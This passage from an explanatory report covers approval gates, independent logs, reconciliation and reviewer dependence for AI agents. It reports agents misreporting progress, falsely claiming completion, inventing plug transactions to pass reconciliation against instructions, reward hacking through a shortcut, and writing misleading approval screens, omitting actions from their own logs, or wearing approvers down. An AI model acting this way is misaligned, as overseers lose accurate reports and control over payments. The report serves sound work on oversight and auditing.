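Tying an approval to an action does not help an approver who has misunderstood the action, and in many systems the agent writes the text on the approval screen. Kodathala and colleagues tested how this affects 15 language models acting as approvers, a job some products now give to models. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. They refused 30 per cent of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 per cent when they saw a card that trusted software had generated from the action itself.

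In one example, a user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent's request included a second recipient. All 15 models approved the request when shown the description, which left out the second recipient, and all 15 refused it when shown the card, which listed both. Everything in the description was true, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. The test also contained a harmful request and a harmless one with identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart from the descriptions alone.

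An approver who sees only the agent's summary has not made a second check, because the checker's miss rate *m* is close to 1 for any fault the summary leaves out, including honest mistakes. If the agent has picked the wrong bank account for the pump supplier, its summary will still name the right supplier, and the approver will confirm the mistake.

Even when the payment is displayed accurately, the approver cannot tell from it whether the firm owes the money. The approver also needs the order, the delivery note and the bank details in the vendor file. These should come directly from the firm's own systems, since an agent that has confused two invoices may well attach the wrong one.

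The fuller display caused some false alarms. The models refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests when they saw the card, and none when they saw the description. Most of these refusals were reactions to dummy text standing in for real messages, and without them the rate would have been about 2 per cent. But a simulated approver who saw only the payee and the amount let 20 per cent of attacks through, compared with 6 per cent for one who saw the full card.

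The card works only if the approver relies on it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote. When the agent's explanation was on the screen, 54 per cent of attacks got past this approver, with or without the card. Removing the explanation cut the figure to 5 per cent. The language models' decisions, by contrast, were almost the same whether or not the explanation accompanied the card. The study tested no people, so it does not show how often a human approver would catch the same attacks.

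### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Bybit used another company's software, Safe{Wallet}, which released Bybit's funds only after at least three authorised people had signed. According to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the attackers altered what the signers saw so that the request looked like a routine internal transfer.

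DL News reported in *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* that the security firm Sygnia had traced the attack to malicious code from the wallet provider's systems and found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own. The signers were looking at the provider's genuine web page, which the malicious code had compromised.

If three signers each independently missed one bad payment in five, all three would miss only one in 125. But the Bybit signers all saw the same false display, so they were likely to miss the same thing, and the second and third signatures added very little. Several managers are in the same position when one agent writes the approval screen they all use.

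The signers approved transactions on a separate hardware device with its own screen, where they could also have checked the data. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that one signer said the web page had looked correct and he had not verified the data on the device before signing. The sealed unit that Nash and Poland described also had its own screen, but officers had to confirm the payment details on it.

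Kodathala and colleagues found almost no measurable benefit from moving the approval to a separate phone, but their simulated attackers never tampered with the display on the agent's machine. The theft is a good reason to expect a second device to help when attackers do tamper with that display, provided the approver reads what the second device shows.

### Silence and repeated requests

Approvers are sometimes unavailable, so an approval system needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In Jing's system, an unanswered request expires as a rejection, and the log attributes the rejection to no individual. If silence counted as consent, the agent could approve its own work by waiting. Naming an absent manager in the log would falsely record that the manager made the decision, as happens when someone else uses the manager's password.

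A system should also block the action when a control is broken. Jing deliberately damaged the system in 32 cases, for example by removing the rules or blocking writes to the log. The system refused to act in all but four of them (87.5 per cent).

Approval is not a safeguard if it comes from someone without the authority to give it. Kodathala and colleagues recount an earlier study in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. The agent asked in the same conversation in which it had received the request, and both answers came from the requester, who did not own the system.

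An agent that can make unlimited requests may also wear the approver down. None of the seven frameworks where the researchers could test for a limit on pending requests had one, and in five of them the model could make 20 requests in a single turn. Against a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked differences, repeated requests always succeeded eventually. Limits on requests, and a lockout after several refusals, reduced the success rate to between 45 and 60 per cent. These rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often the approver overlooks a difference, but they suggest that limits alone do not solve the problem.

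### One decision, one payment

A reusable approval amounts to a standing permission. One version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to reuse an approval. It blocked all of them once the executor marked each approval as used.

Marking an approval as used does not prevent a repeated action if the agent can obtain a new approval for the same decision. Suppose a manager approves a single transfer of $500. The bank makes the transfer but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again. If the software checks only whether the old approval code has been used, it may issue a new one, causing the bank to make the transfer twice.

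Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents that had attempted a high-risk action and received an uncertain result proposed an equivalent action again. Agents did so in 39.8 per cent of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58.0 per cent when the confirmation went missing, 46.0 per cent after a timeout, 31.0 per cent after an ambiguous result, and 24.0 per cent after a restart or a handover to another agent. Rates for the three model families in the study were between 36 and 44 per cent.

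Their remedy is to count uses of the manager's decision instead of uses of the code. The system keeps one permanent record for each combination of an action and a confirmation, along with the number of uses, *b*, that the manager allowed. It then enforces

payments made ≤ payments started ≤ authorisations issued ≤ *b*.

For the $500 transfer, *b* is 1, and a second request based on the same confirmation returns the existing record. If the firm owes another $500, the manager has to confirm again.

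The system marks the record as in progress before it contacts the bank, so a crash still leaves a record that money may have left. Every retry carries the same reference number, and a bank that recognises the number returns the earlier result instead of paying again. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at awkward moments, no action took effect twice. If the bank does not recognise the number, the system can limit how many payments it authorises but cannot guarantee that only one goes through.

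Approval also depends on correct settings from the configurer, the person who sets the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and thresholds. The controls on approval and reuse apply only to actions that somebody has marked as risky. When Xu and colleagues wrongly gave a read-only label to tools that change things, 97.1 per cent of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

Models from the same company can differ in whether they avoid a double payment on their own. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested this with nine requests to pay again for the same data. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every request, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. A firm that relied on the model's caution could therefore lose this protection by switching to a cheaper model.

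### Payments that stay under a limit

Most firms require a second approval only above a certain amount, and the software that makes the payment has to enforce that limit. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on a request for a $1,200 refund, where a support worker's limit was $500. When the refund tool did not enforce a limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. When software enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through, but in nine of 60 trials the agent issued a smaller refund that the customer had not agreed to. To prevent this, the software would also have to require the customer's acceptance or a manager's approval.

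An agent can also stay under a £500 limit by splitting a £4,800 payment into ten payments of £480. In the simulated attacks by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting worked every time when the gateway checked each payment separately, and never when it added up recent payments. By default, their gateway requires fresh approval when an agent's actions within ten minutes number more than five or total more than $200.

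A ten-minute total would miss payments spread over a week. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by agents, keeps running totals for the day, week and month. The totals include money reserved for payments in progress, so an agent cannot exceed a limit by starting several payments before any of them counts. The money stays reserved after a signed payment has left the system, because the agent could still send the payment.

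If each agent had its own full allowance, several agents could together exceed a limit. In *Concordat*, an agent that hands work to another also hands over part of its own budget, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance through a handover, but the developers fixed this.

### Recording the decision

The component that carries out the action should also record that it has used the approval. Jing gave it this job because a separate recording step could fail unnoticed, leaving the approval valid.

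Jing's log also lost entries without warning when several programs wrote to it at once: 9.66 per cent with two programs, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight. Making the programs take turns and forcing each entry onto the disk reduced the loss to zero in every test, but each entry then took about four and a half times as long to write. The software also skipped damaged lines when it read the log, so a separate check has to count them.

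Searching the log also became slow. Finding a recent approval among 50,000 entries took 164 milliseconds, and a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach that many entries within a month or two. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut the search time to less than one millisecond.

A complete log can still leave doubt about who approved an action. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks and, as far as they could tell, none produced a signed approval that an outsider could verify. The frameworks stored the decision without a signature, so an auditor who found a "yes" would have to trust whoever had access to the storage.

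### What the combined controls stopped

Jing tested the four-role system on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to alter or misuse an approval, and the 32 deliberate breakdowns. Five of the disguised actions could not have run on any system, so the main results cover the other 117.

| Controls in place | Disguised dangerous actions permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
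|---|---|---|
| None | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Rules that examine the text of a command | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| All four roles and a check of the exact bytes | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| All of these and an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The final drop, from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent, came entirely from the sandbox, an operating-system feature that restricts which files a program can change. The sandbox works even if no one recognises that an action is dangerous. Jing acknowledges that the division of roles did not produce the whole improvement.

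The sandbox also caused all six refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox did not, so the agent received permission and then could not act on it. Giving both the same list of folders would presumably prevent many of these refusals.

None of these figures measures how a human approver would perform. A request for approval counted as permission, as it did for the models that Jing only told to seek approval, so a careful person who said no would have improved the results. This may also explain why the final system still permitted 23.0 per cent of openly dangerous actions, apparently 17 of the 74, since the gate may have correctly sent some of them to a human.

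The sandbox result in the table comes from a simulation. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox, and 66 of these gave a usable test. Five of the 66 (7.6 per cent) took effect, including one genuine escape from the sandbox. The simulation had also predicted five, but not the same five. Jing also ran 88 actions both with and without the sandbox, which gives better evidence that it works. The sandbox stopped 45 actions that otherwise got through, and no action got through only when the sandbox was on.

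One independent researcher designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran the tests on a single Windows computer. The comparison with models that were only told to seek approval is also uneven, because it used 59 disguised actions and 30 ordinary tasks instead of 117 and 54. The gap between 7.7 per cent and roughly 90 to 100 per cent is probably too wide to be due to the samples alone, but its exact size means little.

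The tests also exposed four faults that Jing had missed when reviewing the design. One made the system refuse every action of certain kinds, which made it look stricter when part of it had stopped working. The reusable approval had looked normal until Jing tried to use it a second time.

### Writing, approving and running code

The same separation can apply to programs that an agent writes. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents in which no party may both write and run code. A writer edits the code but cannot run it. A gate approves the exact contents by their digest, and any later edit voids the approval. An executor runs only the approved contents, cannot change them, and saves its results in a new folder.

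In the simplest case, an agent edits a file of build instructions and a human must approve it before the instructions run. The approval command, which only a human can issue, covers the file, any files it directly includes and the scripts it calls. The agent cannot add options when the instructions run, so it cannot change what they do after the human has read them.

Two agents can also divide the work, with a builder that writes and compiles a program and a runner that executes it. The builder has no authority to run the program, and the runner cannot alter it. The agent in charge of both hands the program to the runner, identifying it by its digest. If a malicious instruction takes control of the builder, the resulting program does nothing until that handover. Compiling a program can itself run code, though, so the builder needs its own sandbox.

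Asking a human about every action would take too much time. L3M therefore lets an agent act without review if the software can undo the action or a human has limited its reach in advance. For other actions, a second model reviews the request and the agent's stated reason. If the reviewer has no objection, the agent may go ahead. If the reviewer objects or gives no clear verdict, the agent may choose a safer method, withdraw the request, or defend it. A human decides only if the two still disagree, and the default answer is no when no human is present.

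Eisenach and colleagues measured the effects of review on 37 programming tasks, reviewing only the commands that agents typed into a shell, a general-purpose command line. Only 2.4 per cent of the reviewed commands reached the stage where a human would decide. Review added a median of 8.6 seconds to each command and increased model calls per attempt by roughly 85 per cent, but made no clear difference to how many tasks the agents completed. Removing the shell, which left nothing to review, reduced the share of tasks solved within three attempts from 41.7 to 27.0 per cent.

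Having a model review requests first saves human attention but relies on the model's accuracy, because the human never sees a request that the model wrongly classifies as safe. The agent writes the reason that the model reviews, and may leave out where a payment detail came from or what private data a message contains. L3M therefore treats review as a backup and relies on each agent's permissions to limit damage.

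## Records kept outside the agent and checks against them

An approval settles what an agent may do, but someone still has to check what it did. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) compared people's decisions with what the software then did. The approved work remained unfinished after seven of 300 approvals. Four public workflows built with the automation tool n8n carried out a protected action even though the approver had rejected it. A record of only the approver's clicks would not show any of these failures.

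To catch such faults, an organisation has to take recording and verifying away from the agent. The agent can still write its report, but other software or another organisation keeps a separate record, and someone compares the two. How far the comparison can be trusted depends on who wrote the separate record and who could have changed it.

### Three kinds of record

The table starts with the record that is closest to the agent and ends with the most independent one.

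| Record | Who can alter it | What it misses | How to test whether it is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action log | Whoever runs the software around the agent, and the agent itself if it can write to the log's folder | Actions inside a script that the agent starts, and anything the software fails to log | Number each entry at the moment of writing, and compare the log with another system's |
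| Logs of the systems the agent acted on, such as a mail gateway or payment system | The administrators of those systems | Actions that took another route, and often which user of a shared account acted | Confirm that no action can bypass the system, and compare counts and totals |
| Records held by outsiders, such as a bank statement | Only the outsider | Approvals, failed attempts and reasons | Check that the opening balance plus the movements equals the closing balance |

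The action log is the most detailed record of an agent's work, but also the least independent of the agent. *Hearsay* (2026) audited 16 frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record. If the harness drops an entry, no second record exists to expose the gap. An agent with its user's full permissions could probably also edit a log kept in ordinary session files, where *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) collected the logs of Claude and Codex agents.

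An organisation can record an agent's activity from outside the agent's software. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes this recording at the agent's boundary from recording inside the software. AgentSight, one tool in the survey, monitors the agent's encrypted traffic and its effects on the operating system from outside the application. If an agent runs a script that sends an email, the action log may show only that the script ran, while a recorder at the boundary can catch the connection to the mail server. But it is harder to tell from a boundary record which agent, or which step of its work, caused the connection.

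A payment system or mail gateway makes its own record, whatever the agent writes. That record is no longer an independent check if the agent has an administrator's password for the system. If the agent and a colleague share an account, the gateway may show that an email left the account but not which of them sent it.

The bank's record is the hardest for the agent to influence. It shows that £4,800 left the account and where the money went, but not whether a manager approved the payment or whether the pump arrived. A mismatch with the bank's record also needs investigating before anyone draws a conclusion, since JoVE's *entries from bank reconciliation* lists timing as a cause of differences alongside errors and fraud. For example, the firm may not have recorded a $25 bank charge yet.

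### Missing entries

Many systems protect logs with digital signatures and hash chains. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. These methods reveal changes to recorded entries but cannot reveal events that were never recorded.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an agent's own log is not enough to verify a firm's claim that a person approved every email the agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also sent email *c* without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, with valid signatures, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, even though the claim is true in the first and false in the second. The only safe answer is that the log cannot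 settle the claim. The log of a mail gateway outside the agent's control would distinguish the two histories, because it would contain *c* only in the second.

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* that shows the same weakness. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of the 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

Sequence numbers reveal some missing entries. If a log runs 41, 42, 44, entry 43 was removed or never written. The numbers do not reveal events that never received one, or entries cut from the end unless another party knows the last number. The software must assign the numbers as it writes the entries. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* describes a tool that gathers records from several frameworks, sorts them by time and only then numbers them. This makes the combined log easier to read, but its numbers will have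 no gaps even if entries went missing earlier.

A control total is a count or sum that two parties calculate separately. Suppose the payment system sent 212 payments worth £384,600 in a week, while the action log lists 211 worth £379,800. The checker then knows to look for one missing payment of £4,800. Totals can also agree because two errors cancel out, so some firms add up the payees' account numbers as well. That sum has no meaning in itself, but it changes if one payment goes to a different account. A simple count would have exposed the lost entries in Jing's log.

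Whoever stores the log should not also store the only copy of the digest used to check it. Quarry Systems' *Audit & guarantee tiers* points out that a person who can rewrite both the log and the digest can make them match. Its stronger option puts the digest in storage where nobody, including the account owner, can overwrite or delete it for a set period, 3,650 days by default. NIST's security catalogue also has rules on protecting logs.

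The software that runs an agent's tools can also sign a receipt for each call with a key the model cannot reach, as in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). The receipt includes the number of results, so if an agent says it found five emails when the search returned three, its claim contradicts the receipt. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) makes the receipts in a process separate from the agent and checks the agent's claims about changes against them before the user sees the reply. It also distinguishes calls that the software rejected before they ran from calls that ran and failed. This matters for payments because a call that ran and failed may still have moved money.

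Receipts have the same limits as other signed records. According to *CATP* (2026), a design for signed authorisation receipts, a receipt cannot prove anything about later entries or undisclosed logs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature identifies who signed a statement but does not make the statement true.

### Reconciling a report

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent reports at the end of a day that it paid 12 invoices worth £31,460, read every delivery note first, emailed every supplier and found no duplicate invoices. The checker splits the report into claims and looks for a record to check each one against, preferably one the agent did not write.

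| Claim | Record that would show it | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid 12 invoices worth £31,460 | The bank's list of payments | 12 payments worth £31,460 | Verified |
| It read every delivery note first | The document system's access log, complete for the day | The agent opened nine of the 12 | Contradicted |
| It emailed every supplier | The mail gateway's log | Ten emails, and an hour of the log is missing | Not verified |
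| There were no duplicate invoices | None, because someone would have to search the invoices again | Nothing | Not verified |

A claim marked "not verified" may still be true, since the two missing emails may have gone out during the lost hour. Zhao likewise leaves the claim undecided when a log is lost, and reports the loss as a separate fault in record-keeping. A checker who counts every gap as a violation will accuse agents of things they did not do. Counting gaps as passes gives the agent, or whoever runs it, a reason to lose logs.

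The checker then has to work from the records to the report. If the bank shows a thirteenth payment that the report never mentions, checking the report's claims will not find it. Auditors work from the report to the records to test whether reported events happened, and from the records to the report to test whether the report includes every event.

Approvals also need to be recorded outside the agent and checked against those records. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a firm requires an approval on its authorisation server for each external email with an attachment. For one email, the server recorded an approval at 10:02:11 that named the recipient and the attachment's digest, and four seconds later the mail gateway delivered an attachment with the same digest to the same recipient. For another email, the agent's log contained a confirmation from the chat window, but the server had no matching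 approval. If the server's log is complete, this second email disproves the firm's claim that a person approves every such email. Proving the claim takes far more work because the checker must match every delivery to an approval.

Zhao also wants the firm to settle the exact claim, the period, the records and the rule for deciding before anyone looks at the evidence. Otherwise a firm that finds an unapproved email can then decide that the rule never covered it.

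### A system that checks claims automatically

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a system that automates much of this work. Language models fill six roles, and an ordinary program coordinates them and alone decides the verdict.

One model first turns the agent's answer and action log into a list of claims. The program uses a digest to tie each claim about a past action to a particular tool call. A second model lists what must be true for the job to count as done. For the final result, it sees only the task and information about the starting state, so the agent's account cannot influence it to accept an easier goal. A critic looks for ways in which a wrong answer could satisfy the list or a right answer could fail it. Of the last three models, one proposes how to make each check, another runs it, and the third reviews whether the evidence is good enough.

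The system separates evidence in the log from evidence in the "world", meaning the files and programs that the agent delivered. A log entry recording a passed test is not enough to show that the delivered program works. If all the evidence for the final result comes from the log, the system marks the result "unverified". A crashed or missing check never counts in the agent's favour. The detector built by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, assesses claims using only the session's records.

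Sun and colleagues tested the system on five recorded attempts at each of 89 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The choice between attempts mattered for 36 of the jobs, where some attempts had passed and others had failed. The system ranked a passing attempt first for 30 of these. A verifier that used the same model to score the written record did so for 24, and the best published version of that verifier, which used another model, did so for about 28. These counts include ties for first place, which may favour a system that sorts attempts into a few verdicts over one that gives fine-grained scores.

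Agents also did better when they could use the checks during their work. With the checks, the same agent solved 11 of 12 problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, compared with eight without them. It completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench jobs, up from 63, and 45 of 50 software-security tasks, up from 37. The agent attempted each task only once in each condition. The work took about ten times as long with checking, and some of the improvement may come from the extra computing rather than from how the system organises its checks.

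In one case, an agent had to write a fast routine for a standard matrix calculation and added a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. The routine got full marks on the benchmark's official tests, but after trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found one for which the shortcut gave a wrong answer. The paper calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the test instead of doing the job. It could equally be an ordinary numerical bug, although the agent had kept the shortcut after one of its own late tests reported a failure of this kind.

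The six misses show three ways automatic reconciliation can fail. In two cases, the system marked a failed attempt as verified because it had compared the result with something the agent had produced. For example, it checked recovered data against a database that the agent had repaired. In two more, it rejected the only good attempt because it read one phrase of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the deciding check.

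The system also sometimes mistook a missing entry for a violation. One log contained the wrong output for a command that should have printed a version number. The checker found no version number and rejected a correct attempt. A stronger model noticed that other entries proved the right version was in use and reversed the verdict.

### Progress reports during the work

Agents on long jobs report progress before the work is finished, and some software uses these reports to decide whether the agent should continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, compared such reports with the true state of the job in a customer-service test where agents help simulated telephone customers. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the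 conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state, without looking at the agent's answer.

Of the 11 models that took the full telephone test, seven attached a label nearly every time and four hardly ever did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right in at least 90 per cent of cases before acting and 87 to 89 per cent after finishing, but in only 5.8 to 11.5 per cent when the job was partly done. Among the five models that did worst mid-job, 82 to 90 per cent of the wrong mid-job labels named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest marked the job as complete too early.

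Some newer models made the opposite mistake, labelling complete jobs as unfinished. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 chose the right label in 74 to 100 per cent of cases in the middle of a job, but in only 48 to 64 per cent once it was complete, and all their wrong labels at that point were of this kind. This mistake is safer than a false claim of success if the software only waits a little longer, but it is dangerous if the agent responds by repeating a payment.

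An agent's circumstances can also change its report even when its work stays the same. In a separate test with scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over, but a requester who read that label would still think the whole job was done.

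Software doesn't have to rely on the agent's report when it can read the state directly. In one run, a customer's connection had to reach 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent declared the job finished and the software stopped. If the software had compared the two numbers, it would have kept going.

### Re-performance and sampling

Some claims cannot be confirmed from any record, such as the claim that an agent understood a contract correctly. To check them, the checker has to redo some or all of the work.

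In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models invoices, bank statements and other documents from invented businesses, and asked for the accounting entries and a final balance sheet. The researchers' software then calculated a second balance sheet from each model's own entries. DeepSeek Chat's reported balance sheet was right in 6.7 per cent of cases, but the one calculated from its entries was right in 47.3 per cent. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. GPT-5 had almost no gap, at about 46 per cent on both measures.

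A program can easily replay the entries, but this tests only the addition. In a smaller set of cases, one model cited the wrong documents for 52 per cent of the entries that had the correct account and amount. Those entries would still add up, so someone has to open the documents to catch the wrong citations.

Nobody can open every document, so auditors check a random sample. If a share *p* of the items is wrong, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong item is therefore

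1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5 per cent, 59 checks give 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of items that are wrong | Random checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The first row applies to the agent that read 60 of 100 files and claimed to have read them all. A requester who picked six file names at random and searched the action log for them would very probably find at least one that the agent never opened.

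The formula assumes a large collection. In a small one, each check leaves fewer items to search, so 45 checks are enough to find one of five wrong items among 100. The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every wrong item they check. If the checker misses a share *m* of them, *p* becomes *p* × (1 − *m*). The invoice checker who misses one error in five therefore needs 74 checks instead of 59.

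If a random sample of 59 items contains no errors, an error rate of 5 per cent or more is unlikely, though some errors may remain. Sampling is also poor at finding a single serious problem. If one of 1,000 payments went to a thief, 59 random checks have only a 5.9 per cent chance of including it. Firms therefore usually check every large or unusual payment and sample the rest. The checker should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent cannot know during the work which items will be checked.

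### Entries made to force a match

A reconciliation is easy to pass if whoever is being checked can add entries until the totals agree. Penrose Labs, a research team in New York, saw this happen in AccountingBench, a 2025 test in which models kept the books of a real software company for a year. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models were typically within 1 per cent of a human accountant's balances after the first month. Later, the balances were off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars.

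The models had to pass reconciliation checks along the way, which should have stopped them as their errors grew. According to Penrose's own account, quoted in a discussion on frontpage, the models passed by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, although their instructions explicitly forbade it.

Human bookkeepers do this too, and accountants call such an entry a plug. A firm may accept one for a trivial difference that would cost more to trace than it is worth. A plug that hides a large error is much worse than a mismatch left visible, because the reconciliation then shows no discrepancy.

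Tumpati and colleagues found a milder form of the same pressure. They told models where the reported balance sheet disagreed with the one implied by their entries, and let them revise it once. In three models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But some sets contained documents that contradicted one another, and the right response was to say so and produce no balance sheet. On these sets, the share of correctly identified contradictions fell by 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and by 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A third model's fall of 13 points could have been due to chance. The models followed the feedback and made the numbers agree even when the documents could not be reconciled.

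An agent that keeps the books should not be able to post adjustments while they are being reconciled with the bank statement. It can list the differences and leave them for someone else to resolve. The checker should also match individual payments instead of balances, because an invented transaction can make the totals agree but will have no counterpart on the bank statement.

A later test suggests that newer models still have difficulty with month-end work. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks at ten simulated companies, each frozen at the end of a month. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 per cent of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt. Each model tried every task eight times, and the most consistent, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 2.6 per cent of tasks on all eight attempts. Some models found a discrepancy early and then left it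 out of the final entry. Mercor does not report how often models invented entries. Each task covers a single month-end, so the benchmark does not test whether errors still build up over a year as they did in AccountingBench.

### Accurate logs of wrong work

A verifier that relies on an agent's log can inherit the agent's error, even when the log is accurate and complete. One Terminal-Bench job was to find the fifth most similar document in a collection. The agent ranked the documents wrongly and delivered the wrong one. Sun and colleagues found that their verifier had approved the answer because it matched the ranking in the agent's own log. With a stronger model, the verifier confirmed only that the log contained this ranking and withheld full approval. Neither result identified the correct document, which requires ranking the documents again by a method that does not start from the agent's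 work.

A more ordinary problem is that a log with thousands of entries, even if complete in theory, goes unread in practice, so a busy requester may ask another agent to summarise it. The summary is another report, which can leave things out or overclaim just as the first one did. In *Hearsay*, language models and a panel of people read the records of agents' runs. Some readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten. But the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records, and the two that were best at naming faults could not tell what the harness had left out.

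An ordinary program is better than a summary for questions with exact answers, such as which files the agent opened or how many payments it sent. Where a summary is unavoidable, each statement should include the number of the log entry that supports it. The requester can then check 14 randomly chosen statements against the log. If a fifth of the summary's statements are wrong, this check has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

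## How much a second human reviewer catches

In the earlier invoice example, the clerk got one invoice in 50 wrong, the checker missed one error in five, and one invoice in 250 went through wrong. This calculation assumes that the checker's one-in-five miss rate holds for this clerk's errors. A checker who trusts the clerk, or who misreads the same smudged figure, will miss more. The value of the four-eyes principle therefore depends on how much the second person's mistakes overlap with the first party's.

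### Putting a number on dependence

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have a standard way to allow for this overlap. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a manual for the US nuclear regulator also known as NUREG/CR-1278, sets out five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. *N* is the share of errors a checker would miss if nothing about the first person's work affected the check. The handbook's formulas give *m*, the share the checker actually misses. The table applies them to a checker with an *N* of 5 per cent and to work in which 10 per cent of items contain an error.

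| Dependence | Miss rate *m* | *m* when *N* is 5% | Items still wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 5% | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 9.75% | 0.98% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 18.6% | 1.86% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 52.5% | 5.25% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

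*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*.

It is as if the checker approved the error without checking in a share *a* of cases and checked properly in the rest. At the five levels, *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1.

Under high dependence, the checker's skill has little effect on the miss rate. Halving *N* to 2.5 per cent lowers the rate only from 52.5 to 51.25 per cent, while reducing dependence from high to low without changing *N* lowers it to 9.75 per cent. A firm whose reviewers miss many errors may therefore gain little from training them unless it also changes how they work.

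The formulas are less exact than they look. Swain and Guttmann chose the values of *a* by judgement and called them interim. They had rejected an earlier set, with steps of roughly 25, 50 and 75 per cent, because the jump from no dependence to low dependence was too large. Yang and Park point out that nobody documented a technical basis for the values and that engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

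Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate *a* from data, using student operators on a reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. But each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the same person performed both actions in each pair. The formulas are better for showing how quickly the protection declines than for predicting an error rate.

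### Why checkers miss visible errors

Swain and Guttmann also estimated how often checkers in a power station miss an error. They put the miss rate at 10 per cent for routine checking with a written checklist and 20 per cent without one. They assumed 5 per cent for a special, one-off check and 1 per cent for a check in which the person takes a measurement. They had no data on checkers in power stations, so they extrapolated from factory inspection and their own experience of weapons production.

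In the factory studies, inspectors found between 30 and 90 per cent of defects. They found the smallest share when defects were rare (1 per cent of items or less), when they watched passively, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect. A person who approves a competent agent's actions often works under all three conditions.

Swain and Guttmann's explanation is that a checker who believes a colleague is reliable expects the work to be correct, and often fails to see an error in plain view. For the same reason, they assumed high dependence between successive checkers and gave no credit for more than two. In an experiment they cite, the first inspection of some electronic assemblies found 45 per cent of the defects, and each of the next two found about 15 per cent more. The three inspections together found about 75 per cent, whereas three independent inspections would have found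 83 per cent. After the sixth, inspectors found essentially nothing new.

Swain and Guttmann knew of no case in their field where knowing that their work would be checked made people careless enough to outweigh the benefit of the check, though some managers worry about this. In the worked example, even under high dependence, the first person's error rate would have to rise from 10 to about 19 per cent to cancel the benefit.

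### Nurses who check each other's doses

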